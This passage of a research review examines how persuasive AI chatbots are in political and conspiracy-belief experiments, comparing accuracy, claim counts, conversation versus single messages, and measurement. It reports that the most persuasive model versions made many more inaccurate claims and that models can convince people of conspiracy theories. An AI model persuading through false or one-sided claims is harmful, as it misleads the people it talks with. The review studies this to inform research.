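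Post-training can also improve both accuracy and persuasiveness. Qwen1.5-72B had an accuracy rate of 74% with the researchers' post-training and 82% with Alibaba's, which also made the model more persuasive.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations, is another exception. It hardly changed their persuasiveness, but it raised their accuracy rate by 4.9 percentage points. This is a little odd, since the researchers had selected the roughly 9,000 examples for persuasion. It probably happened because many of the examples came from GPT-4o, which was already more accurate than the Llama models.

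Some Llama conversations combined imitation with reward-model selection. For the largest model, the combination raised the persuasive effect from 7.6 to 9.9 percentage points. If the two methods' effects on accuracy add up, the model's accuracy rate should also have risen by about 2.7 percentage points, since one method alone raises it by 4.9 points and the other lowers it by 2.2.

Reward-model selection did not clearly make commercial models less accurate. In the third study, it made them 0.80 percentage points more persuasive and changed their accuracy rate by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.1 to 0.5. A model can also be inaccurate without being especially persuasive. Grok-3 had the lowest accuracy rate in that study, 69%, and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, whose rate was 81%.

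These exceptions suggest that the trade-off is a side effect of particular prompts and training methods, but they don't show that it is easy to avoid. Someone who cares only about persuasion has no reason to add a training step that only improves accuracy.

### Do the false claims do any of the persuading?

Two things could explain why accuracy falls when persuasion rises. False claims might be more persuasive, since an invented statistic can fit an argument better than any real one. Or people might be persuaded by the amount of information, and models might become less accurate as they supply more of it. A model that has to supply 25 facts about rail fares probably starts with well-known ones and then moves on to obscure ones, which it is more likely to get wrong.

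If a model persuades people through false claims, making it more truthful will also make it less persuasive, and campaigns will resist. If the false claims are only a by-product, a campaign loses little by using a more accurate model.

To test whether made-up claims increase persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the accuracy rate by 2.5 percentage points and, if anything, made the model slightly less persuasive (a change of −0.73 percentage points, −1.74 to 0.28).

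This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction to fabricate changed the model's accuracy rate by only 2.5 points, and 73% of its claims still passed the fact-check. The experiment therefore can't show much about what a thoroughly dishonest model could do. Testing that would require a model that lies in most of its claims.

The researchers also looked across all the randomised conditions and fitted an equation of this form:

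attitude change = *a* + *b* × claims + *c* × inaccurate claims

An extra accurate claim adds *b* to the predicted change, and an extra inaccurate one adds *b* + *c*. In the third study, *b* was 0.31 and *c* was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 percentage points more persuasion and an extra inaccurate one with only 0.01. In the second study, the figures were 0.49 for accurate claims and 0.14 for inaccurate ones, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the studies showed that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones.

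Results from the contest with expert humans were somewhat different. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims a group made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (an R² of 0.89), while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Within individual conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of claims matters, whether or not the claims are true.

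The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is not strong evidence on its own, because it comes from only thirteen groups and the number of accurate claims is harder to measure than the total. One model identifies the claims, but another must then judge whether each one is accurate, and its mistakes add noise. That noise would make the number of accurate claims a worse predictor even if only accurate claims mattered.

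The evidence conflicts on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones or hardly at all. Either way, false claims have no advantage, which favours the by-product explanation. But none of these studies randomly assigned how many of a model's claims were false while keeping the total number of claims fixed. An experiment that did so would give a much clearer answer.

Participants were also bad at noticing the errors. In the contest with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The question about lying may miss some doubts, since a person can think a figure is wrong without thinking anybody made it up. Still, a correlation this close to zero suggests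 that the audience won't do much to keep persuaders honest. Even if a campaign can use a more accurate model at no loss, it gains little from doing so.

### Counting false claims instead of their share

An accuracy rate can give a misleading picture of a conversation when the number of claims changes at the same time. The researchers used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training method. These had a persuasive effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, they contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying gives the number of claims of each kind:

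| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 | 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 |
| All other claims | 5.6 − 0.9 ≈ 4.7 | 22.1 − 6.6 ≈ 15.5 |

The share of inaccurate claims nearly doubled, but their number rose about sevenfold. A person who talked with one of the most persuasive versions received between six and seven false or doubtful claims in a few minutes, instead of about one. The number of accurate claims also more than tripled.

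Whether a participant ends up better informed depends on what she remembers and whether she can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If she could tell them apart, she could ignore seven inaccurate claims and still benefit a lot from 15 accurate ones. Participants apparently couldn't, so the ratio of accurate to inaccurate claims matters. It was about five to one in the average conversation and less than two and a half to one in the most persuasive conversations.

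These counts are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages instead of counting the inaccurate claims in each conversation. If the conversations with the most claims were also the least accurate, the true number of inaccurate claims is higher than the table shows. The journal version also revised the figures slightly, to 22.5 claims and 30.0% inaccurate, which gives 6.8 inaccurate claims and 15.8 others.

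An accuracy rate also doesn't measure what a persuader leaves out. A chatbot arguing for rent control could make 20 accurate claims in favour of the policy and never mention a study that found harm. It would score 100%, but the participant would still get a one-sided view of the evidence.

### Do more facts always persuade more?

The by-product explanation relies on information being what persuades people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* casts doubt on whether asking a model for more information still makes it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le compared the exact information prompt from the *Science* experiments with a plain request to persuade. They ran two experiments in 2025 with newer models and about 19,000 people in total. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side on a $15 minimum wage or on cheaper college tuition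 for illegal immigrants.

The information prompt was no more persuasive overall than the plain prompt. In the first experiment, the information prompt shifted 13.9% of people to the chatbot's side on the minimum wage, and the plain prompt shifted 13.3%. On tuition, the information prompt did slightly worse, at 19.6% against 21.0%. The second experiment gave similar results.

The information prompt worked very differently across models, which the averages do not show. It reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. It slightly increased the effects of the Claude and Grok models in both experiments, but those increases are small compared with their margins of error and much less certain than the reduction for GPT-4.1.

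To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The use of sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's attitudes moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relation. GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt, so the information prompt may have steered it away from a strategy that worked. But the researchers did not assign the strategies at random, and a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to somebody who is already being persuaded.

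*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) is a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The model was less persuasive when the researchers forbade it to use facts and evidence, and they concluded that these were an important part of how the models persuaded.

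Chen, Kalla and Le object that a ban on facts may make the model perform worse overall. A chatbot that can't cite anything has to dodge direct questions, and somebody who asks what a candidate did about inflation and gets a vague reply may lose patience. Part of the drop in persuasion would then come from the awkward conversation rather than the missing facts. The *Science* experiments avoid this problem because the researchers asked the model for more facts instead of banning them, and this information prompt did make it more persuasive.

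In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI in one condition to messages of human length at human speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI became 4.2 pp less persuasive. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. These results fit the idea that information matters most. But the limit also made the AI's messages much shorter and slower, so this test shares some of the weakness of a ban on facts.

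These results could all be true. If the plain prompt already leads a newer model to offer plenty of facts, removing them would make it less persuasive, while asking for more would do little. The two issues Chen, Kalla and Le studied may also matter, since Americans have already heard many of the arguments about them. It no longer looks safe to assume that an information prompt makes every model more persuasive. Where it doesn't, the prompt could make a model less accurate without making it more persuasive.

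### What the model argues for, and which model it is

Accuracy also depends on the position a model defends. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates in all three countries. The models may have learned from text in which claims supporting right-wing candidates were less accurate, or the fact-checking may have been harsher on one side. Either way, accuracy rates from two studies may differ simply because the models defended different positions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had the same prompt throughout, yet its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across 60 policy issues.

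The position an AI argues for can be false, as well as the claims it makes in support. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compares how well AI spreads false beliefs with how well it corrects them. The paper describes two possibilities. Truth might have an advantage because there is more and better evidence for true claims, or a flood of apparent facts might work about equally well for true and false beliefs. As its title indicates, AI can persuade people of conspiracy theories, so any advantage truth has isn't enough to prevent this.

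The differences between models may be larger still. In the contest with expert humans, which used models from 2025 and 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The comparison is useful because a campaign that doesn't use AI will probably use people, who also get things wrong. An AI persuader with an accuracy rate of 80% could be more or less accurate than the people it replaces.

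The highest accuracy rate so far comes from the experiment on warning labels, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran in July 2026 with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They used the information prompt and fact-checking procedure from the *Science* experiments. The model made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the *Science* average, and 95.7% of them passed the fact-check. The researchers suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy, but note that they tested only one model.

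The *Science* average is a low baseline for the new model's claim count, however, because it covers all prompts and many small models. Under the same information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and GPT-5.6 Terra made about 8.5. Shorter conversations explain only part of the gap. If GPT-4o's conversations were of average length for the *Science* experiments, it made more than three claims per message. The newer model was far more accurate but also made fewer claims, and nobody knows how accurate it would be if it made 25 per conversation.

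The experiment does show that a chatbot can persuade people with few false claims. GPT-5.6 Terra made roughly one inaccurate claim every three conversations, counting the many borderline scores of exactly 50 as inaccurate. Support for the position it argued for rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, though these were issues on which views shift relatively easily.

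## What changes when a conversation replaces a single message?

In the *Science* experiments, talking with an AI shifted attitudes considerably more than reading a text by the same AI. Another large study found almost no difference between the two. Later experiments suggest that a conversation persuades largely because it has room for more relevant evidence, and the two results may conflict less than they seem.

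### Two studies with different answers

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to read a 200-word message instead of chatting. A conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points further than GPT-4o's message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

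Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024. One was about immigration (1,862 US adults) and the other about politics in school classrooms (1,819). The model argued against whatever view the participant already held. It did this in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's age, religion, party and other details
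- a six-turn conversation in which the model gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model introduced no arguments of its own and helped people find their own reasons to change their minds

A control group read or chatted about board games.

Argyle and colleagues predicted that the persuasive effect would grow in that order, but it didn't. Effects mostly fell between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration its effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers say they could detect differences of 2 points or more.

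If conversation had added 3 pp here too, the experiments would very probably have detected it. A gain of 41% or 52% would have been much easier to miss, because on effects of 2.5 to 4 pp it amounts to 1.0 to 2.1 pp, which is mostly below what the experiments could detect. So conversation may have about the same proportional advantage in both studies, but a smaller gain in percentage points where the effects are smaller. This reconciles the studies only partly, because a real gain of 1 or 2 pp should usually have put the argumentative conversation ahead in both experiments, and some of the static messages did at least as well.

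### Models, issues, length and starting views

The choice of issues may explain why the effects in Argyle and colleagues' experiments were so small. They picked two topics because those topics divide Americans, while the *Science* experiments covered 707 issues, many of them presumably less familiar. GPT-4 is also an older model than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Participants' starting views don't explain the small effects. Nobody in Argyle and colleagues' experiments already agreed with the model, and in the *Science* experiments people who initially disagreed moved more than average (15.2 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for everyone).

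The two studies had nearly the same number of turns, six in one and an average of seven in the other. But the *Science* conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues describe theirs as lasting a few minutes at most. They also instructed the model to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, while the most persuasive prompt in the *Science* study was an instruction to provide facts and evidence.

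Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they checked that the model made similar arguments in every format. They had GPT-4o summarise each participant's text in one sentence and found that the summaries overlapped heavily. This makes for a cleaner test of interaction. It may also remove much of the reason for having a conversation, since one that repeats the message's main argument has little to add. (A one-sentence summary can't show how many supporting facts the model gave, so the conversations may still have contained more.)

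The comparison with the generic message is slightly unfair because the model knew participants' background details in the conversations but not when it wrote that message. The tailored message is the fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the generic one. Personalisation also added only 0.43 percentage points in the *Science* experiments, so such details don't seem to matter much.

### What else comes with a conversation

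A persuader in a conversation can respond to what the participant says. The participant also sees more words, usually gets more factual claims, and spends longer on the subject. An experiment that compares a conversation with a 200-word message changes all of these at once.

A conversation can contain far more text than a single message. In the contest with expert humans, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words, more than nine times the length of the static messages in the *Science* experiments. If 1,900 words of conversation persuade better than a 200-word message, the extra length may explain the difference, so the comparison shows little about the effect of conversation itself.

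Comparing long conversations with short ones doesn't show which feature of a conversation matters. Participants in the *Science* experiments could stop after two turns, and those who were starting to agree with the AI may have been more likely to continue. To find out which feature matters, researchers have to change one at a time and randomly assign participants to the different versions.

Two results cast doubt on responsiveness as the main reason AI conversations persuade. The motivational interview, which relied almost entirely on listening and responding, was often the weakest of Argyle and colleagues' four methods. In the *Science* experiments, telling the model to use deep canvassing, by drawing out people's views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

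### Shorter and slower replies

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed in the contest with expert humans, they aimed for 51 words per message and a 92-second wait before each one, about the pace of the champion debaters. The models were bad at hitting a word limit, so the researchers corrected the limit every day:

new limit = (51 − share × average so far) / (1 − share)

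Here "share" is the fraction of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words per message over the first half, its limit for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. Messages averaged 55 words in the end.

The resulting loss of 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) came from the length or the speed of the messages. Conversations ran for 6.4 turns with the limit and 6.5 without it, so people leaving early doesn't explain the loss, and the AI could still respond to whatever the participant wrote.

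The limit removed about four fifths of the AI's words and two thirds of its claims, but the AI kept roughly 70% of its persuasive effect, or almost 10 percentage points. Most of the effect seems to come from the first few hundred words.

Time alone probably doesn't explain the loss. At a normal speed, a 294-word reply takes a little over a minute to read. A 55-word reply takes about 15 seconds, but people had to wait a minute and a half for it. If people read everything, the limited conversations took longer per turn and were still less persuasive.

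The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer words from that of slower replies. A pause gives people time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may leave less time for this. Waiting could also bore people, and participants enjoyed the limited conversations less. Testing long messages at slow speed and short ones at high speed would distinguish the effects of length and speed.

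The number of claims may matter more than the number of words, since it was more strongly associated with persuasion when the researchers put both into one statistical model. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and a persuader who makes more claims may also be better in other ways.

### Cutting the words, cutting the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied the content of conversations about conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and gave their reasons. A model restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After three rounds of chat with an AI that argued against the theory, they rated their confidence again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or higher.

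The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. These are four of its conditions:

| Instruction to the AI | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (standard) | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Persuade, as briefly as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Inform rather than persuade | 1,340 | 33.2 | 11.6 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 829 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

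Asking the AI to be brief halved the number of words, with no sign that it became less effective. Belief fell 2.7 points further than in the standard condition, after adjustment for starting belief, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 6.9. With 137 people in the brief condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. A large loss of effectiveness is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

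The number of claims also fell by about a third, so this doesn't test the effect of word count alone. The shorter conversations had 3.0 claims per 100 words, compared with 2.2 in the longer ones. The model mostly dropped its attempts to build rapport and kept its evidence.

In the table, conversations without evidence had about a third of the effect of the standard condition. They were longer than the brief conversations and still responded to the participant, and the model put as much effort into rapport as in the standard condition. Length and friendly interaction therefore cannot explain most of the standard effect.

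However, the instruction also banned critical thinking and alternative explanations. Such a broad ban is open to Chen, Kalla and Le's objection that the AI may simply become a worse conversation partner. One participant complained that the AI "didn't really address my questions".

The results from the brief conversations can be consistent with those from the contest with expert humans, where shorter messages reduced persuasion by 4.2 pp, because the cuts differed so much in size. In the contest, going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If the entire 4.2 pp came from lost claims, and every doubling adds the same amount, each doubling adds about 2.6 pp. In the brief conversations, going from 17.7 claims to 26.2 is little more than half a doubling, which would add about 1.5 pp. Costello and colleagues had almost no chance of detecting a loss that small. This estimate is rough, since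 support for a policy and belief in a conspiracy theory are different outcomes.

Another explanation, from Costello and colleagues, is that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. Across both their experiments, conversations with more specific factual claims didn't produce larger changes in belief. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of one puzzling photograph may need a good explanation of that photograph rather than 20 other facts.

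### One tailored message instead of three rounds

The second experiment compared the formats directly, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants. Some had the usual three rounds of chat. Others read a single message that the AI wrote after seeing their reasons for believing the theory. The control group chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Adjusted for starting belief, the message's effect was an estimated 79% as large as the conversation's (58% to 101%). Costello and colleagues conclude that a large effect doesn't require a conversation, though a conversation may add to it.

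That result is consistent with the *Science* experiments. If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a message, the message has 71% of the conversation's effect; if it is 52% more persuasive, the message has 66%. Both figures are inside the interval from 58% to 101%. But the interval also includes 100%, which would mean that conversation adds nothing, so the experiment can't settle the disagreement between Hackenburg and Argyle.

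The single message here responded to the participant's own reasons, so it lacked only the follow-up exchanges of a conversation. An ordinary static message, such as a campaign leaflet, can't respond to each reader's reasons and might keep much less of the conversation's persuasive effect.

The conversations also contained 44 claims on average, compared with 19 in the single messages. At 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims, the extra claims would add about 3.1 points, and the measured gap between the formats was 2.8. By this crude calculation, the extra claims could account for the conversation's whole advantage, with no contribution from the back-and-forth. A better test would be to put all 44 claims in the single message and see whether the gap disappears. It might not, because 44 claims in one block of text could be tiring to read, and a conversation may help simply by breaking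 them up.

### The meta-analysis asked about something else

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders is larger in conversations than in static messages. It combined twelve estimates comparing AI with humans, seven from static messages and five from conversations, and found no significant difference between the formats. Because every estimate is relative to humans, this result doesn't show whether AI itself is more persuasive in conversation.

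Suppose an AI and a human each shift attitudes by 6 pp with a static message and 9 pp in a conversation. Conversation makes both 50% more persuasive, but the AI's lead over the human is zero in both formats. The meta-analysis would correctly report that the AI's lead doesn't differ between formats, but it would not detect the gain from conversation.

It is also weak evidence about the effect of format. None of the seven studies it drew on contributed estimates for both formats, so any difference between formats is mixed up with differences in model and subject. Most of the static estimates come from versions of GPT-3, and most of the conversational ones come from Claude. The static estimates are mainly about health or politics, while one of the conversational estimates is about answering quiz questions.

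### Does conversation make the scaling curve steeper?

If larger models gain more from conversation than smaller ones, scaling curves for static messages understate how persuasive future models will be in conversation. In the *Science* experiments, conversation added 3.60 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 2.94 for the smaller GPT-4o, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

But only these two models had static messages, and they differed in post-training and in some of the issues they argued. The 0.66 pp gap between the two gains is also small. To measure it with a margin of error of 0.66 pp, an experiment would need about 12,000 people in each of four groups (assuming the unexplained standard deviation of 18.5 from the first section).

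A proper test would cross model size with format. Researchers would take open models of several sizes, give them the same post-training, and randomly assign each participant both a model and a format. They could then fit this equation:

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + *c* × dialogue + *d* × dialogue × log₁₀(compute)

"Dialogue" is 1 for a conversation and 0 for a static message. The slope is *b* for static messages and *b* + *d* for conversations, so *d* measures whether the format changes how much persuasion increases with model size. If conversation adds the same 3 percentage points for every model, *d* is zero. If it makes every model 40% more persuasive, *d* is positive, because 40% of a large effect is more than 40% of a small one. A steeper slope in percentage points therefore wouldn't prove that large models are especially good at conversation.

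The experiment would also need to match length. A large model may write longer replies than a small one, and conversations are much longer than 200 words. One solution is a static message with as many words and claims as the average conversation with the same model. Another is to show participants the transcript of a conversation the AI had with somebody else, so that they read the text of a real conversation but none of it was written in reply to them.

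Such an experiment is feasible if the models are far enough apart in compute. Suppose the two slopes differ by 0.5 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The gain from conversation would then differ by 1.5 pp between two models a thousandfold apart. Estimating that difference with a margin of error of 1.5 pp would take about 2,300 people per group, or 9,400 for two models and two formats. A good chance of detecting it would require about twice as many people, which is still fewer than took part in any one of the three *Science* studies.

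It is unclear whether model size would affect persuasiveness more in a conversation than in a single message. It might, because a small model can often write one passable message but may become incoherent when a participant raises an unexpected objection. But if larger models mainly help by supplying more claims, the extra claims may add little, since people may already be getting more than they can absorb.

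### More room for errors

A longer exchange usually exposes people to more false claims, even when the accuracy rate stays the same. In the second conspiracy experiment, messages contained an average of 19 claims and conversations an average of 44. At a hypothetical error rate of one in ten, the average message would contain about two false claims and the average conversation more than four.

The conversations in that experiment also used more claims per point of persuasion. Compared with the control group, the single message reduced belief by 10.3 points with 19 claims (1.8 per point), and the conversation reduced it by 13.1 points with 44 claims (3.4 per point). If the claims were equally accurate in both formats, someone persuaded by conversation would encounter almost twice as many errors for the same change in belief.

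Unlike the reader of a static message, a participant in a conversation can question a doubtful claim. But this helps only if she notices the problem, and participants in the contest with expert humans mostly didn't.

### Paid attention

All of these participants had agreed to take a survey for money. Many of the *Science* participants chatted for longer than they had to, apparently out of interest, but they had already set the time aside and were sitting in front of the chat window. Conversations in the contest with expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

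A campaign needs to know how many people each format will reach. If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a message, 71 full conversations have the same total effect as 100 messages read to the end. At 52%, it takes 66 conversations. A campaign that can get 100 people to read a short text but only 20 to chat for nine minutes should send the text. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that exposure to content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

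Even paid participants were less willing to finish a conversation than a single message. In the second conspiracy experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% for the single message. Five of the 18 who left the conversation never received a reply because of a technical failure. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unpersuaded, the conversation's advantage over the message shrank from 2.8 points to 2.2.

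Attention is less of an obstacle when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. A company that wanted its chatbot to persuade these users would already have their attention, while a campaign would first have to draw people to its own chatbot.

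## Do answers on an attitude scale show that minds have changed?

Most of the results so far come from questions that participants answered minutes after reading or chatting, but a campaign needs people to still agree with it on election day. Someone whose rating rises from 45 to 56 may have changed her mind, or she may be trying to help the researchers or agreeing for the moment with the only side she has just heard. Follow-up surveys suggest that some of the reported change is real and that most of it fades within months.

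### Sliders, five boxes, yes or no

The *Science* experiments, the contest with expert humans and the experiment on warning labels all average three answers on 0–100 sliders, so a careless answer on one slider counts for only a third of the result. One of the three statements is negative (the policy "would be a bad idea"), and the researchers reverse its score. This reduces the error from people who agree with whatever they read. If someone moves all three sliders 12 points to the right without thinking, her average rises by only 4 points, since (12 − 12 + 12) / 3 = 4.

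Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report the three answers separately. Across their whole sample, support rose by 11.4 points, agreement that the policy would have good consequences rose by 9.0, and agreement that it would be a bad idea fell by 11.6. Agreeing with every statement would have raised the last number, so it can't explain much of the shift.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used a coarser measure. Participants chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each step is equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point slider, so someone who moves from 60 to 68 might tick the same box twice. For their main results, Chen, Kalla and Le recoded the answers as 1 for anyone who took the chatbot's side and 0 for everyone else, including people in the middle. They had planned this in advance because the result, the change in the share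 of people on the chatbot's side, is easier to interpret.

Recoding can make two models with the same average effect look very different. Suppose 50 people start at 20 on a slider, another 50 start at 45, and the researchers count anyone above 50 as a supporter.

| | People who start at 20 | People who start at 45 | Average rise | New supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | stay at 20 | move to 61 | 8 points | 50% |
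| Model B | move to 36 | stay at 45 | 8 points | 0% |

Model B did persuade people, since someone at 36 is much less hostile than someone at 20. The yes/no version does not show this change because nobody crossed the cut-off.

Something similar happened in the first of the two 2025 experiments. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots moved the average answer by 0.57 steps, or 14% of the scale, and increased the share of supporters by 20 percentage points. On the minimum wage, they moved the average almost as far (0.52 steps, or 13%) but won over only 14% of people. The likely reason is that people started closer to the middle on tuition, where the average answer was 2.83 out of 5. On the minimum wage, the average was 4.15 in favour of a rise, and the chatbots argued against one. A participant who went from "strongly agree" to the middle moved two steps but was still not counted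 as won over.

Effects in that study are shares of people, while effects in the *Science* experiments are distances on a slider, so 20 points in that study isn't twice as large an effect as 10 pp in the *Science* experiments. A scaling curve based on yes/no answers could also have a different shape, rising steeply wherever many people are just short of the cut-off.

Recoding even reversed the order of some close results:

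| | Full scale (steps) | Yes/no (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, minimum wage | 0.518 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4, minimum wage | 0.460 | 12.7 |
| Information prompt, tuition | 0.581 | 19.6 |
| Plain prompt, tuition | 0.556 | 21.0 |

These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Claude came first on both issues on both measures. The information prompt did no better overall than the plain one in the yes/no results, but it was slightly ahead on both issues on the full scale (0.545 against 0.492 on the minimum wage). That lead could also be due to chance, but it makes the evidence against the information prompt somewhat weaker than it is on the yes/no results alone.

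### Small concessions and changed votes

In the US experiment in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the election study by Lin and colleagues, participants placed themselves on a slider from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). In the published peer reviews, one referee pointed out that a committed voter could easily move from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had crossed 50. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that the slider forces a contrast between the candidates, and asked whether this had inflated the effects. A rating of 50 could also mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring.

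Lin and colleagues replied with results from another question, which asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day and included options for a third candidate and for not voting. After participants talked with the pro-Harris model, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). The pro-Trump model increased Trump's share by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3). In Canada and Poland, the changes were around 10 points among people who hadn't supported the model's candidate at the start.

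This is a convincing reply to the worry about trivial concessions. Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert humans supports the same conclusion. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different groups of humans. But this evidence doesn't address the worry that people say what researchers want to hear, because someone who would move a slider to be helpful could also pick a different candidate. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. Hiding the purpose makes the desired answer harder to guess, but it may also have made people less wary than they would be of a campaign's chatbot.

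### Why a reported shift may mislead

A distortion that adds 2 points to every model's measured effect raises the scaling curve without changing its slope. If the distortion is larger for some models than for others, it also changes the slope and could create or hide part of the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, could inflate the results for all models equally or distort the comparison between them. Someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that praises a policy can easily guess that her second rating is supposed to go up. People in a control group who chatted about cats and dogs have no such cue, so subtracting their average doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a small model truly moves people by 5 points and a large one by 9. If demand adds 2 points to both, the effects look like 7 and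 11, and the gap of 4 is still correct. But if the small model rambles, people may not be able to tell which side it is arguing for. If demand then adds 1 point for the small model and 3 for the large one, the effects look like 6 and 12, and the gap is 6 instead of 4.

A chatbot that lists 25 facts in favour of one side makes its aim obvious, and some participants may feel they ought to be convinced by so much evidence. Part of the information prompt's advantage in the *Science* experiments could then come from participants politely reporting more agreement than they feel. Or participants could react against the obvious aim and report less change than occurred, in which case the true advantage is larger than the measured one.

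The best-known test of demand effects in political surveys found little sign of them. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the measured effects, and even paying people to give the expected answer didn't change them consistently. The result is reassuring, but none of the experiments involved a long conversation with a persuader, which gives people much stronger hints about what answer is expected.

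Pressure to stay consistent with the first rating would instead make AI look less persuasive than it is. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to write down their reasons for that rating before the chat, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. If people report only four fifths of the change they feel, true effects of 5 and 10 points are measured as 4 and 8. The difference between them, and therefore the slope, also shrinks by a fifth.

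People's tendency to keep their second rating consistent with their first could help explain why the scaling curve looks flatter for dialogues than for static messages, since only the dialogue participants rated the issue twice. But it can't be the main reason, because it would have to remove about 45% of the effect to lower the slope from 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute to 1.59 pp. The studies of repeated ratings by Clifford and colleagues and the later re-test found a slight reduction at most.

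Participants can also agree sincerely but briefly. When they give their second rating, they have just heard one side of an argument and haven't yet talked to a friend or come across the other side, so the opinion they report may fade within a week. This could help some persuaders more than others. A model that sends long messages instantly leaves participants little time to think of objections, so its lead over a slower persuader may be largest in the first few minutes.

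Inattentive answering mostly makes persuasion look weaker than it is. If a tenth of participants ignore the chatbot and answer at random, every measured effect shrinks by a tenth, and so does the slope. Their answers also add noise, which makes small differences between models harder to detect. If people skim some models' replies more than others', for example because those replies are long and full of statistics, the measured effects of those models would shrink more. It's debatable whether that is an error, because people outside a survey skim too.

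### Telling participants what the chatbot wants

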